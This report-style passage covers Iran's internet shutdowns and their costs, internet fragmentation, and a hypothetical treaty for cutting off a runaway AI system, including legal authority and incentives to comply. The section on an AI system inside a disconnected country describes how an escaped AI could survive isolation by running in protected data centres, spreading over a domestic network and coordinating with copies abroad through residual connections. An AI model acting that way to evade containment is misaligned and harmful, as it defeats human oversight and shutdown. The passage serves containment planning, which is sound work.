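Iran has gone further than any other large country in making its network separable from the global internet. Its international traffic passes through two gateways. A research institute owns one, and the state's Telecommunication Infrastructure Company owns the other, which carries most of the traffic. Iran has also built the National Information Network, a domestic system of websites and services that can keep working when the gateways close.

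| Shutdown | Length | Main method | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About 6 days | Withdrawing some BGP routes and discarding packets | Share of Iranian address blocks announced abroad fell from 85 to 55 per cent |
| September 2022 | About 2 weeks | Cutting mobile networks at night | Roughly 100 hours offline |
| June 2025 | Nearly 12 days | Filtering at the gateway | International traffic down about 90 per cent |
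| January 2026 | Nearly 3 weeks | Discarding packets at the gateway | Computers visible from abroad down 98 per cent |
| February to May 2026 | 88 days | Discarding packets at the gateway | Traffic well under 1 per cent of earlier levels |

Most of these figures come from *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) and *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026). The length of the 2025 shutdown comes from the Internet Society, and the traffic figure for the last shutdown comes from Cloudflare (2026), a company that delivers web content.

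In 2019 Iran cut itself off by withdrawing hundreds of routes, as Egypt had. In 2026 it kept announcing 80 to 88 per cent of its address blocks, about the normal share, but the gateway discarded the packets that arrived, so the country still looked online to anyone watching only BGP. On 8 January, traffic fell to almost nothing a little over two hours after the first sharp drop.

Internet scans can mislead too. After each of the 2026 shutdowns, they showed about 3.6 times as many Iranian computers as before. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka probed these addresses and found that equipment at the gateway was answering for machines that did not exist. Replies came even from addresses that cannot belong to a device. Anyone checking whether a country had disconnected or reconnected would need to test from several places whether traffic gets through.

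The June 2025 shutdown is the closest of these cases to isolation as a defence, because the government justified it as protection against Israeli cyberattacks. There is little public evidence that it worked. In September 2026 Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, argued that filtering had weakened the country's security, partly because so many people used VPNs to get around it, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*.

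VPNs didn't help during the January 2026 shutdown because they need a working connection. Iranians who reached the outside internet did so mainly by satellite, using Starlink terminals. Activists had smuggled in around 50,000 of these since 2022, although owning one is illegal. The government jammed the signal, and some areas lost up to 80 per cent of packets, but the terminals worked much better elsewhere. Iranians also used apps that pass messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth. They downloaded one of them, Noghteha, more than 72,000 times in three days, according to Aceto and colleagues, who warn that nobody has independently audited its security.

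The January shutdown harmed more than business. In its first days, the authorities also cut the domestic network and landlines, so many people could not phone each other. Security forces killed thousands of people during protests that month (SBS, 2026), while the country was largely unable to communicate with the outside world.

Service abruptly but only partly returned on 26 May 2026. Two days later, OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reported connectivity at 86 per cent of its earlier level and traffic at about 40 per cent. Filterwatch (2026), a digital-rights project that follows Iran, attributes such gaps between connectivity and traffic to a "hybrid" shutdown, in which the gateways are open but the state limits their capacity. By September, access had reportedly returned to its level before the latest restrictions, when it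 was already heavily filtered.

### How much the shutdowns cost

The clearest estimate for Iran comes from the fact-checking group Factnameh, in ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). It multiplies the country's daily GDP by the share that comes from the digital economy:

4 per cent × $1,016 million = about $41 million a day

The communications ministry's estimate is equivalent to $32 million to $38 million a day, depending on the exchange rate. An official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct loss at $30 million to $40 million. Fox News (2026) reported an estimate of $1.56 million an hour, or about $37 million a day, from the monitoring group NetBlocks' COST model.

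At least three of the four estimates are based on the size of the digital economy, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The formula treats the whole digital economy as stopped, although many domestic services kept running. It also leaves out losses in the rest of the economy, including factories and shops that use the internet. The chamber's official thought that indirect losses would raise the total to between $70 million and $80 million a day.

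About 108 days of internet shutdown in 2026 would have cost Iran around $4.4 billion at $41 million a day, or a little over 1 per cent of its annual GDP. The losses fell mostly on people with little protection. Between 300,000 and 500,000 people in small online businesses faced ruin, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day*, and only about 3 per cent of workers in the digital economy had insurance.

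Top10VPN used the COST tool to estimate that internet disruptions cost Russia $11.9 billion in 2025, out of $19.7 billion worldwide. The site reviews VPNs and campaigns against shutdowns, so it has some reason to prefer high figures. It says $3.73 billion of the Russian total is only a rough approximation, covering a restriction that let through just the first 16 kilobytes of many Western web pages. Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) puts the loss to local businesses from the March 2026 shutdown in Moscow at up to 1 billion roubles (£9.4 million) a day.

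These figures would be far too low for a richer country. By the same formula, a hypothetical economy of $30 trillion a year, roughly that of the United States, would lose about $8.2 billion a day, or $58 billion a week, if 10 per cent of it were digital. That weekly loss is close to the cost of the $60 billion cut in the earlier example. Because that cut would avert only 30 per cent of a $2 trillion loss, or $600 billion, officials could justify it only if they thought the disaster was at least 10 per cent likely. A cut lasting a few hours would be much easier to justify, but none of the Iranian shutdowns was that short.

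### Whether the internet has already fragmented

Whether national shutdowns show that the internet is already breaking up depends on what counts as a break. The standard typology comes from *Internet Fragmentation: An Overview* (2016), which William Drake, Vinton Cerf and Wolfgang Kleinwächter wrote for the World Economic Forum.

"Internet Fragmentation: An Overview" defines technical fragmentation as conditions in the infrastructure that keep systems from fully working together and exchanging packets, such as incompatible address formats. Governmental fragmentation consists of policies that constrain or prevent some uses of the internet, such as blocking websites or requiring data to stay in the country. Commercial fragmentation has the same effect but comes from business practices, such as a video service blocking viewers from abroad. The paper lists 28 kinds of fragmentation and rates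 them partly by how deep their effects are and whether anyone intended them.

The categories overlap. When Iran's gateway discards packets, the government is the cause, but the result fits the technical definition. The typology is still useful here because it separates cuts that engineers can reverse in minutes from cuts that depend on a law or a contract.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects to the idea of fragmentation in *Will the Internet Fragment?* (2017). He argues that the internet's technical core remains whole because almost everyone gains from a network that reaches everyone else, and a country that left permanently would lose most of that benefit. In his view, states instead seek "alignment", meaning network borders that match their own, so that they can apply their laws to the data and companies inside.

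Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly support Mueller's view of the core. Russia, China and Iran still use the same protocols and appear in the same routing table as everyone else. Even during its 88-day shutdown, Iran kept announcing most of its IPv4 addresses. However, it withdrew nearly all its routes for IPv6, the newer address format, in January. Those routes were still missing in late May, but they had carried less than 1 per cent of the country's incoming traffic.

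Somebody in Tehran may be unable to load a foreign page even though the route to it still exists, because the route carries no traffic. An intact routing table is therefore weaker evidence of a working connection than Mueller's argument might suggest. Shutdowns have also become more common. Top10VPN counted a record 212 major shutdowns in 28 countries in 2025, although its total includes blocks on single social networks.

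Russia is the best example of alignment. Its white list favours services with servers in Russia, and the separate address blocks would give the operators something close to a national network inside the global one. But Russia still has reasons to stay connected, and the list keeps growing because people need more services than the authorities first allowed.

None of these networks is part of a bloc. When Iran cut itself off in January 2026, its gateway disconnected from several foreign networks, including Rostelecom, the state-owned carrier of Russia, which is friendly to Iran. Shutdowns are poor evidence of whether blocs are forming. Chips, cloud services and AI models are better places to look.

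### An AI system inside a disconnected country

A state that can censor its whole network can usually cut it off, because both require control of the points where traffic passes. Egypt cut its network off in 20 minutes and Iran in a little over two hours, which is fast enough to matter in the early stages of an AI failure. The prospects for a global cut are much worse.

Few democracies could do the same today. The United States, for example, has no gateway through which all its traffic passes. It could build one over several years, but later governments could then easily use it for censorship, even if that violated human rights law.

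Cutting a country off would do least to stop AI systems already running inside it. Egypt kept its banks connected at first, and Iran built a domestic network so that important services would survive. Data centres are among the things a government most wants to keep running, and an AI system would have the most computing power there. A system on Iranian servers could have kept working through all 88 days of the shutdown and spread to other machines on the domestic network.

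An AI system inside Iran might not have lost contact with the outside world. During the deepest part of the shutdown, 1,228 addresses at HostIran, a hosting company behind the national gateway, were visible from abroad on at least 12 of 14 days. In total, about 1 per cent of the usual number of Iranian computers were visible. That was a blackout for most people, but an AI system could coordinate with copies abroad over a tiny fraction of normal capacity, as the earlier example of a 99 per cent cut showed.

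The exceptions that censors make are also wrong for containing an AI system. When Iran partly restored access in January 2026, it allowed ChatGPT and the software site GitHub but continued to block WhatsApp. An official trying to contain an AI system would probably want to do the reverse, letting messages between people through and cutting access to code and AI services first. Officials would need to write a list of exceptions for AI emergencies in advance, based on what the system could use. They would still have to send people into the country's own data centres to find the system and switch it off.

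## What an isolation treaty would have to say

An official who has to cut off an AI system needs to know in advance which services to spare and whether other governments will cut it off too. States usually settle such matters by treaty. None seems to have published a draft on isolation, so every article of the hypothetical Geneva protocol is a reconstruction. But researchers have drafted treaties to prevent dangerous AI, and parts of them would still be useful if prevention failed.

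### What states had accepted by December 2026

The nearest thing to a commitment is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan. Some countries may have signed later, since the declaration remains open, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

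The developers promised to build in ways of stopping any model operations "within their control", even when a model is still in training or only their own staff use it. This is useful, but it doesn't cover a model that has escaped the developer's control, such as a copy on somebody else's hardware. The signatories also want rapid alert systems and a common way to classify incidents. Governments recognised a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Nobody promised to disconnect anything at another state's request. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked teeth, Stanciuc reports.

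Britain wants to take international AI rules to the G20 in 2027, according to *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (Libnanews, 2026). On 30 November Andy Burnham called the plan the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A duty to isolate would fit under human oversight, but Burnham does not seem to have proposed one.

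At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). A day later he asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Isolation would also need verification, but these proposals mostly concern the period before a failure.

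### Texts a drafter could borrow from

In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" in a speech that accompanies Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention*. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in wartime, and Smith wanted governments to also protect them from state cyberattacks in peacetime. His first rule would have barred states from targeting technology companies or the private sector, according to MIT Technology Review's *Do We Need a Digital Geneva Convention?*. Microsoft's *A Digital Geneva Convention to protect cyberspace* calls for a legally binding agreement, but governments never negotiated one.

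Smith was asking governments not to attack, which requires little of them on an ordinary day. An isolation protocol would require them to disrupt their own economies within hours, possibly because of a mistake in another country, so it would be harder to get them to agree and then to comply.

Among texts about AI, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) comes closest to asking for an isolation protocol. It came from the Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together scientists from China and Western countries. The statement calls on national authorities to write a global contingency plan for severe AI incidents and proposes emergency preparedness agreements that cover incident reporting and tripwires (warning signs agreed in advance). It does not specify what the plan should contain.

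*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes that states first sign a convention on broad aims and then negotiate separate protocols, so that a dispute over one subject need not delay the others. The paper lists nine possible protocols and suggests starting with one on public safety. Isolation could be covered in that protocol or in its own. The paper recommends preparing partly because governments might otherwise respond rashly to a sudden AI crisis.

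The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people, has done the most detailed drafting. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has 15 articles and would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and create an international agency to enforce the ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe a version led by the United States and China, and concede that the political will for it does not exist. An isolation treaty would not need the training ban, but it could use the provisions for inspectors, chip registers and orders to switch machines off.

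Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and suggested a treaty that would require governments to pause development of any model that public AI safety institutes found to pose an unacceptable risk. A pause keeps a model from becoming more capable but does not affect a copy that has already escaped.

### An agreement that waits for a crisis

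States may refuse to sign any of this until something goes badly wrong. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), therefore recommends writing agreements now and leaving them dormant until a crisis makes them politically possible. It examines the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concludes that attempts to build institutions from scratch after a crisis are likely to fail.

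One example of a treaty drafted in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. American officials had a full draft years before other governments were ready to agree. Chatham House gives three conditions for such a text to work: states must already have settled its scope and main obligations, they must be able to adapt its parts to the crisis, and they should rely on existing enforcement bodies.

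The nuclear accident conventions are arguably a better example. States adopted them five months after Chernobyl, helped by guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1984 and 1985.

Five months is quick for diplomacy but far too slow to stop a system that can copy itself in minutes. The Kigali Amendment took more than two years to enter into force after states adopted it. A treaty that had been drafted but not ratified before the first large failure could therefore help only with later ones. For the treaty to help during the first, states would have to ratify it beforehand, though its duties could stay inactive until a failure occurred.

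Chatham House suggests that governments could draft an agreement first and defer arguments over enforcement, sharing of costs and limits on sovereignty until it enters into force. This approach is less attractive for an isolation treaty, because officials would face those questions in the first hour of an isolation. The same paper puts binding global action on crises involving autonomous systems decades away at best, so the secretary-general's one-year deadline looks optimistic.

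### Scope and trigger

The scope article would cover any AI system running on a member's territory or under the control of its companies. This borrows from Cass-Beggs and colleagues, who would make each state responsible for its "sphere of effective control". Germany and the United States would then both be responsible for an American cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt, which is useful because either might be able to act first. The article should also cover military systems, as Scholefield and colleagues would prefer for their own treaty, because an escaped military system could be the most dangerous kind.

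The *Tentative Draft* would instead have states register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would be a good list of places to search first, but it would miss the server in the earlier example, which can run a model with a trillion parameters on only eight such chips. The duty to isolate therefore has to apply to unregistered machines too, even though nobody knows where they all are.

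No published text has a usable trigger for isolation. Training thresholds are unsuitable because they measure the computing power used to train a model, not whether anyone still controls it. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about four times the computing power that the institute would allow, but that is no reason to isolate it. The tripwires in the Venice statement are closer to a usable trigger, but the statement does not define them.

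A reconstructed trigger would require that the operator has tried and failed to stop the system, and that the system has crossed a border or could do so within hours. Any cut that extends beyond individual data centres would also require confirmation from a second source with its own data, because most alarms from a single source would be false.

The notification article could copy the nuclear convention's duty to warn "forthwith" but would change what the warning must contain. The warning would include the addresses and accounts the system is using, and digital fingerprints of its files so that others can search for copies.

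### Graded duties to isolate

Two provisions of the *Tentative Draft* come close to a duty to isolate. If inspectors cannot be sure what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. The agency may also limit the bandwidth between chips, or between chips and the rest of the data centre. The limits are meant to distinguish permitted use from forbidden training, but the same equipment could slow an escaping model in an emergency.

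Neither provision tells a government what to do about a system that is already spreading. The following levels are entirely reconstructed, including the times.

| Level | What each affected state must do | Deadline | Order lapses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have developers and cloud companies stop the system and block its accounts | 1 hour | 7 days |
| 2 | Cut the affected data centres off, including outgoing traffic | 6 hours | 3 days |
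| 3 | Cut data traffic between affected countries, except for listed services | 24 hours | 1 day |

The first deadline is realistic for a company with a central stop system like OpenAI's. The last deadline would be hard for the United States to meet because it has no national gateway like Iran's. A democracy may be better off accepting a slower cut than building a gateway that later governments could misuse.

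States would also have to give their officials the legal power to carry out each level. The institute's draft already obliges members to pass laws that punish forbidden research, so a duty to legislate is not unusual. Without that legal power, an American official could receive a valid international request and still need a judge's approval to act on it.

### Hospitals and other vital services

The *Tentative Draft* obliges states acting against a dangerous project to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". A government acting in haste could use that exception to justify almost any harm. An isolation protocol needs a list instead of a general exception, and states would have to write it in peacetime.

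The reconstructed article would protect what a service does, but not every machine it uses. A hospital needs its telephones, patient records and links to the ambulance service, but it can probably manage for a day without the AI model that drafts its letters. Each exempt service would use separate blocks of network addresses, as Russia now requires for approved sites, so that engineers could keep it connected without leaving a connection open for everyone else. Each service would also have to practise working without AI.

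Governments would be tempted to abuse the list. One could keep its largest AI data centre running by hosting a few hospital records there and declaring the building essential. The institute's draft includes a provision, written for inspectors, that states should try not to put AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers. If states followed it, engineers could also isolate an AI data centre without disconnecting a hospital. Most cloud regions mix the two today, and separating them would take years.

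### Inspection

States would want proof that the others had disconnected. Under the *Tentative Draft*, any member can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. A majority of a 15-member council must approve it, and the host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The host and the accuser both have to approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

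These rules suit a hidden training project, which takes weeks or months. They are too slow for isolation, because a model can copy itself to another country in minutes. Finding a majority also takes time. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the council object within 12 hours. An isolation protocol should copy that rule. It would also have to lift the yearly limit during an emergency, since one failure could involve more than 20 sites.

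Most of the checking would have to rely on equipment already in place. The institute's draft lists tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic, which could show within minutes whether a data centre had stopped running. To check that connections between countries had been cut, the reconstructed article would require test messages in both directions from several places, because routing data and scans both gave a false picture of Iran's shutdowns.

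The inspectors would need their own means of communication. Stationing some of them permanently near large data centres would also help, because flights may be hard to arrange when airlines have lost their booking systems.

Scholefield and colleagues favour an international body for inspections because it could reduce suspicion between states. Scher and colleagues put more weight on the United States and China checking each other independently. Isolation probably needs both, since neither government is likely to stay disconnected for long on an agency's word alone.

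### Help, expiry and disputes

A country may suffer badly from a failure that began elsewhere, or from disconnecting to protect others. The treaties on preventing dangerous AI do little to help such a country. The closest existing text is the second convention adopted after Chernobyl, on assistance in a nuclear accident. Under it, a country can ask any other member for help, and that member must promptly decide whether it can provide it. No member is obliged to send help, and one that does may ask to be reimbursed.

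Chatham House also proposes cross-border rapid-response teams and regional centres where poorer states could share equipment for investigating incidents. A reconstructed article would go further and create a fund to pay part of the cost of any cut a state makes under the protocol. Members of the institute's proposed agency would contribute according to a version of the UN's scale, and contributions to the fund could be set the same way.

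The agency's emergency procedure is a good model for expiry. The director could change certain technical limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Thirty days is far too long for a network cut, because an economy the size of the United States would lose about $8.2 billion a day by the earlier estimate, or nearly $250 billion in a month. The times in the table are therefore much shorter, and the widest cut lapses first. Members could renew an order, but each time they would have to show why the danger remained.

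Short time limits also guard against governments that want to prolong a shutdown for other reasons, as Russia's government has done with mobile internet. Such a government could stay disconnected after the order lapsed, but it could no longer claim that the treaty required it.

The institute's draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would add an adjudicator for disputes between states. Neither process would be fast enough to decide whether a cut should begin. Under the reconstructed rule, a state would obey first and argue afterwards, as companies would under the American kill switch bill, and would receive compensation if the order turned out to be unjustified. A state would have to give 12 months' notice to leave the treaty, as in the institute's draft, so that none could withdraw during an emergency.

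### Why a state might stay online

Even the best-drafted duty to isolate fails if governments do better by ignoring it. Suppose two states, A and B, both have copies of a failing system. A state loses 3 by isolating and 10 if the failure is not contained, in arbitrary units. Containment works only if both isolate. Let g be what a state gains by staying online while its rival is offline, for example by taking the rival's customers.

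| | B isolates | B stays online |
|---|---|---|
| A isolates | A: −3, B: −3 | A: −13, B: −10 + g |
| A stays online | A: −10 + g, B: −13 | A: −10, B: −10 |

If both states isolate, A loses 3. If A then cheated by going back online, it would lose 10 minus g, where g is its gain from reconnecting. That is worse for A unless g is more than 7. When g is below 7, neither state has a reason to leave, so the agreement is stable once both have carried it out.

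Getting there is harder. If B stays online, A loses 13 by isolating and only 10 by staying online as well, so two states that distrust each other can both end up doing nothing. Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B will isolate. A does better by isolating if

q > 3 / (10 − g)

If A gains nothing from cheating (g = 0), it needs to be more than 30 per cent confident in B. That threshold rises to 50 per cent if g is 4 and 75 per cent if g is 6.

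More members make this worse. If 50 other states must all isolate and each is 98 per cent reliable, the chance that they all will is only about 36 per cent, which is just enough when g is zero. The model exaggerates the problem because real containment is rarely all or nothing, but it suggests starting with the few countries that host most of the large data centres.

Inspection shortens the time in which a state can gain by cheating. Suppose g is 8, so that isolation is not stable without inspection. If inspectors expose any cheat halfway through the cut and the other state then reconnects, the cheat gains 4 instead of 8, and the state that isolated alone loses 11.5 instead of 13. Isolation is then stable, and each state needs to be only about 33 per cent confident that the other will isolate.

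Compensation can remove a state's fear of isolating alone. Suppose each state deposits 4 with a neutral fund, and a state that stays online forfeits its deposit to a rival that isolates. If B stays online, A now loses 9 by isolating and 10 by staying online. If B isolates, A loses 3 by isolating and 14 minus g by staying online. As long as g is below 11, A does better by isolating, whatever B does. The fund would still need inspectors to establish who had cheated.

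No legislature is likely to hand a deposit of 4 units to an international fund. If 3 units represent the cost of a three-day cut in an economy like that of the United States, about $25 billion, then 4 units are about $33 billion. A deposit of 1 unit would still lower the confidence A needs from 30 to 20 per cent when g is zero.

Trade could also encourage states to join and comply. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits from AI the most promising incentives for joining a treaty, and the Venice scientists suggest making access to markets depend on compliance. A state would have a reason not to cheat if it expected the countries that make AI chips to cut off its supply.

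The game also assumes that both governments know the failure is real. If they instead think it is real with probability p, the expected loss from staying online is only 10 × p, and mutual isolation is stable only if p is at least (3 + g) / 10. With g at 2, that threshold is 50 per cent. A shared, trusted way to confirm an alarm may therefore improve compliance more than a harsher penalty would.

The size of g depends mostly on how long the cut lasts. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up. On that estimate, three days offline would give a rival little commercial advantage, but three months might give it a lot. This is another argument for orders that lapse quickly.

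In a military crisis, a disconnected state may be unable to detect an incoming attack or respond to it, so g could be larger than any deposit. The protocol would have to exempt early-warning and command links that the AI system had not reached, and each side would largely have to trust the other's account of which links those were.

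## Who may order isolation and who can refuse

Until states sign an isolation treaty, a government that wants to cut off another country has to rely on existing law that was not written for runaway AI. The main sources are the UN Charter, the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and the customary law on when a state may break an obligation in an emergency.

A hypothetical case shows the limits of these rules. A failing AI system is running in data centres in a permanent member of the Security Council, and copies of it are appearing in other countries. The host government denies that anything is wrong and vetoes any action. Other governments want to know whether they may cut their own links to the host, and whether they may act against the machines on its territory.

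### What the Security Council can order

Under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace. Article 41 then lets it choose measures short of armed force, which may include "complete or partial interruption" of economic relations and of postal, telegraphic, radio "and other means of communication". That wording is broad enough to cover the internet. UN members must carry out such a decision. Under Article 48, the Council can also choose which members act, so it could address an order to the few countries where the largest carriers and cloud companies are based.

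The Council can recognise a threat even when no government is at fault. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace and security. But it called on states to lift their travel restrictions, so the case is a better precedent for recognising a threat than for isolating anyone. The Council has used Article 41 to ban flights to and from a country, as it did with Libya in 1992, but it seems never to have used the article to disconnect a country from the internet.

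In the hypothetical case, the host is a permanent member of the Security Council, so it can veto an order to isolate its own systems. A Council decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. A party to a dispute must abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Article 41. Article 40 allows the Council to call for provisional measures that do not prejudge anyone's rights. A short disconnection while experts examine the evidence would fit that description, but the host can veto it too. The General Assembly has no veto, but it can only recommend disconnection.

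### What states can do under the ITU constitution

The constitution of the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, gives individual states much more freedom. Article 34 lets a state cut off private telecommunications that "may appear dangerous" to its security, or that are contrary to its laws, public order or decency. The state must follow its national law in doing so, which means the article gives officials no powers they don't already have under that law. An American official would still face the legal gaps that Colgan and colleagues found.

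Article 35 goes further and lets a state suspend its international service, either entirely or only for certain countries or kinds of traffic. The suspension may apply to outgoing, incoming or transit traffic. The only condition is that the state immediately notifies every other member through the ITU's secretary-general.

The other governments in the hypothetical case may therefore cut their own links to the host without a vote, proof or the host's consent. Trade agreements may promise access to networks, but they usually have exceptions for national security.

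Article 35 is an odd basis for isolation because it sets so few conditions. A government does not have to give a reason, so it can suspend service to contain an AI system, punish a rival or silence its own citizens. It can also stop traffic in transit, so a country with many cables can disconnect neighbours that have nothing to do with the failure. Article 40 partly limits this right by giving "absolute priority" to telecommunications concerning safety of life, and a suspension that blocked emergency calls would be hard to reconcile with that priority.

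These articles do not oblige any state to cut its links. A country may stay connected to the host, and the system's traffic can then reach everyone else through that country.

### Acting on another state's territory

Cutting one's own links leaves the system running in the host country. If another government broke into the data centres remotely to delete it, many states would regard this as a violation of the host's sovereignty, so that government would need a legal excuse. The host's consent would be enough, even if given secretly. Without it, the most likely excuse is necessity.

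Article 25 of the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets the conditions for pleading necessity. The Articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has accepted these conditions as customary law. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation or if the obligation it breaks excludes the plea.

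The International Law Commission (2007) interprets these conditions strictly in its commentary on the articles. The danger must be objectively established, and the state that acts is not the only judge of it. Some uncertainty about the future is acceptable if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the danger. A single unconfirmed alarm would therefore not be enough to justify isolation, though the host's denial alone would not rule it out.

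The "only way" condition is probably the hardest to meet. The commission excludes the plea if lawful means are available, even if they cost more or are less convenient. A government can lawfully cut its own links, so it would have to show that this had failed or could not work in time. It would also have to show that deleting the system would not seriously harm the host, for example by taking down hospital records stored in the same building. If the government had ignored obvious warnings before one of its own companies let the system escape, the host could argue that the government had helped cause the emergency.

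The commission's most encouraging precedent is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil after other remedies had failed. No state protested, and governments later agreed a convention to cover such cases. But bombing a wreck outside British territorial waters is very different from attacking a data centre inside a major power.

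The *Caroline* affair is closer in this respect. In 1837 British forces entered the United States and destroyed a ship carrying recruits and supplies to Canadian insurgents. The American secretary of state answered that Britain had to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The two governments did not close the incident until 1842.

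Modern law on force is stricter than it was in 1837, and the International Law Commission did not intend necessity to excuse military action abroad. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence only if an armed attack occurs, and it is unclear whether damage by a program that nobody controls would count as one. Some states, including the United States, claim a right to strike armed groups in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them, and they might extend the argument to an AI system. But all five permanent members of the Security Council have nuclear weapons, so bombing a data centre in one of them could easily do more harm than the AI failure.

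Countermeasures are another possible excuse. If the host knowingly lets its territory harm other states, it is probably breaking international law, and an injured state may then break some of its own obligations to the host until the host complies. The injured state may not use force, its response must be proportionate, and if it is wrong about the host's breach, it has itself broken international law. Suspending a data-sharing agreement would fit these limits much better than deleting files on foreign servers.

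A state that relies on necessity may still owe compensation for the damage it causes. The commission leaves the states to agree on the amount.

### What ICANN and the carriers did in 2022

Russia cast a veto close to the hypothetical one on 25 February 2022, when it blocked a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. Three days later Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, to impose strict sanctions on Russia in the domain name system (DNS). He wanted ICANN to revoke the domains .ru, .рф and .su, help revoke the security certificates of sites using them, and shut down root servers in Russia, according to Digital Watch's *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space*.

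ICANN refused Ukraine's request within days. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that it acts to keep the workings of the internet from being politicised and has "no sanction-levying authority", according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off*. He also said that for national domains, ICANN mostly validates requests from authorised parties in the country concerned, and that the agreed policies do not let it disconnect a domain on its own initiative, according to internetnews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022). RIPE NCC, which hands out internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, also declared itself neutral.

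A request to contain an AI system would not be a sanction, so Marby's first reason might not apply, but his procedural reason still would. ICANN could presumably accept a request from a country that wanted to isolate itself, but in the hypothetical case the authorised parties are in the host country and would not ask. This obstacle matters less than it seems to, because removing names from DNS is a weak way to isolate a system.

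Some carriers behaved differently. On 3 March Cogent, an American company and one of the world's largest carriers, told its Russian customers that it would end their service at 5pm GMT the next day, citing economic sanctions and the uncertain security situation. Madory (2022), in *Cogent and Lumen curtail operations in Russia*, found that two large Russian networks lost their Cogent connections five minutes after the deadline. Three days later the state carrier Rostelecom and the mobile operator Megafon still had theirs. Cogent was trying to accommodate customers who wanted a few more days to find other providers, according to the Benton Institute's *Key US provider of Internet to Russia cuts service there*.

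Lumen, the top international carrier for Russia, first stopped selling new services there and then decided to leave. It cited the security risk, fear of action by the Russian state and the integrity of the internet, according to Computing's *Internet backbone provider Lumen leaves Russia*.

Madory knew of no earlier case of a backbone carrier disconnecting its customers in a country of Russia's size. Russia stayed online, and Rostelecom could still buy connections from companies such as Vodafone, Telecom Italia Sparkle and Arelion. The disconnection also affected other countries, because the two Russian networks that Cogent cut off carried traffic for Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

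Carriers can therefore disconnect a country's networks without an order from anyone, but they can also delay. Cogent had a commercial reason to give its customers a few days, and in an AI emergency a delay that long could make disconnection ineffective. An isolation protocol would need contracts or national laws that bind carriers in advance. It could not rely on ICANN unless ICANN's members and the governments that advise it first changed its policies.

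### Who has the authority to stop an AI system

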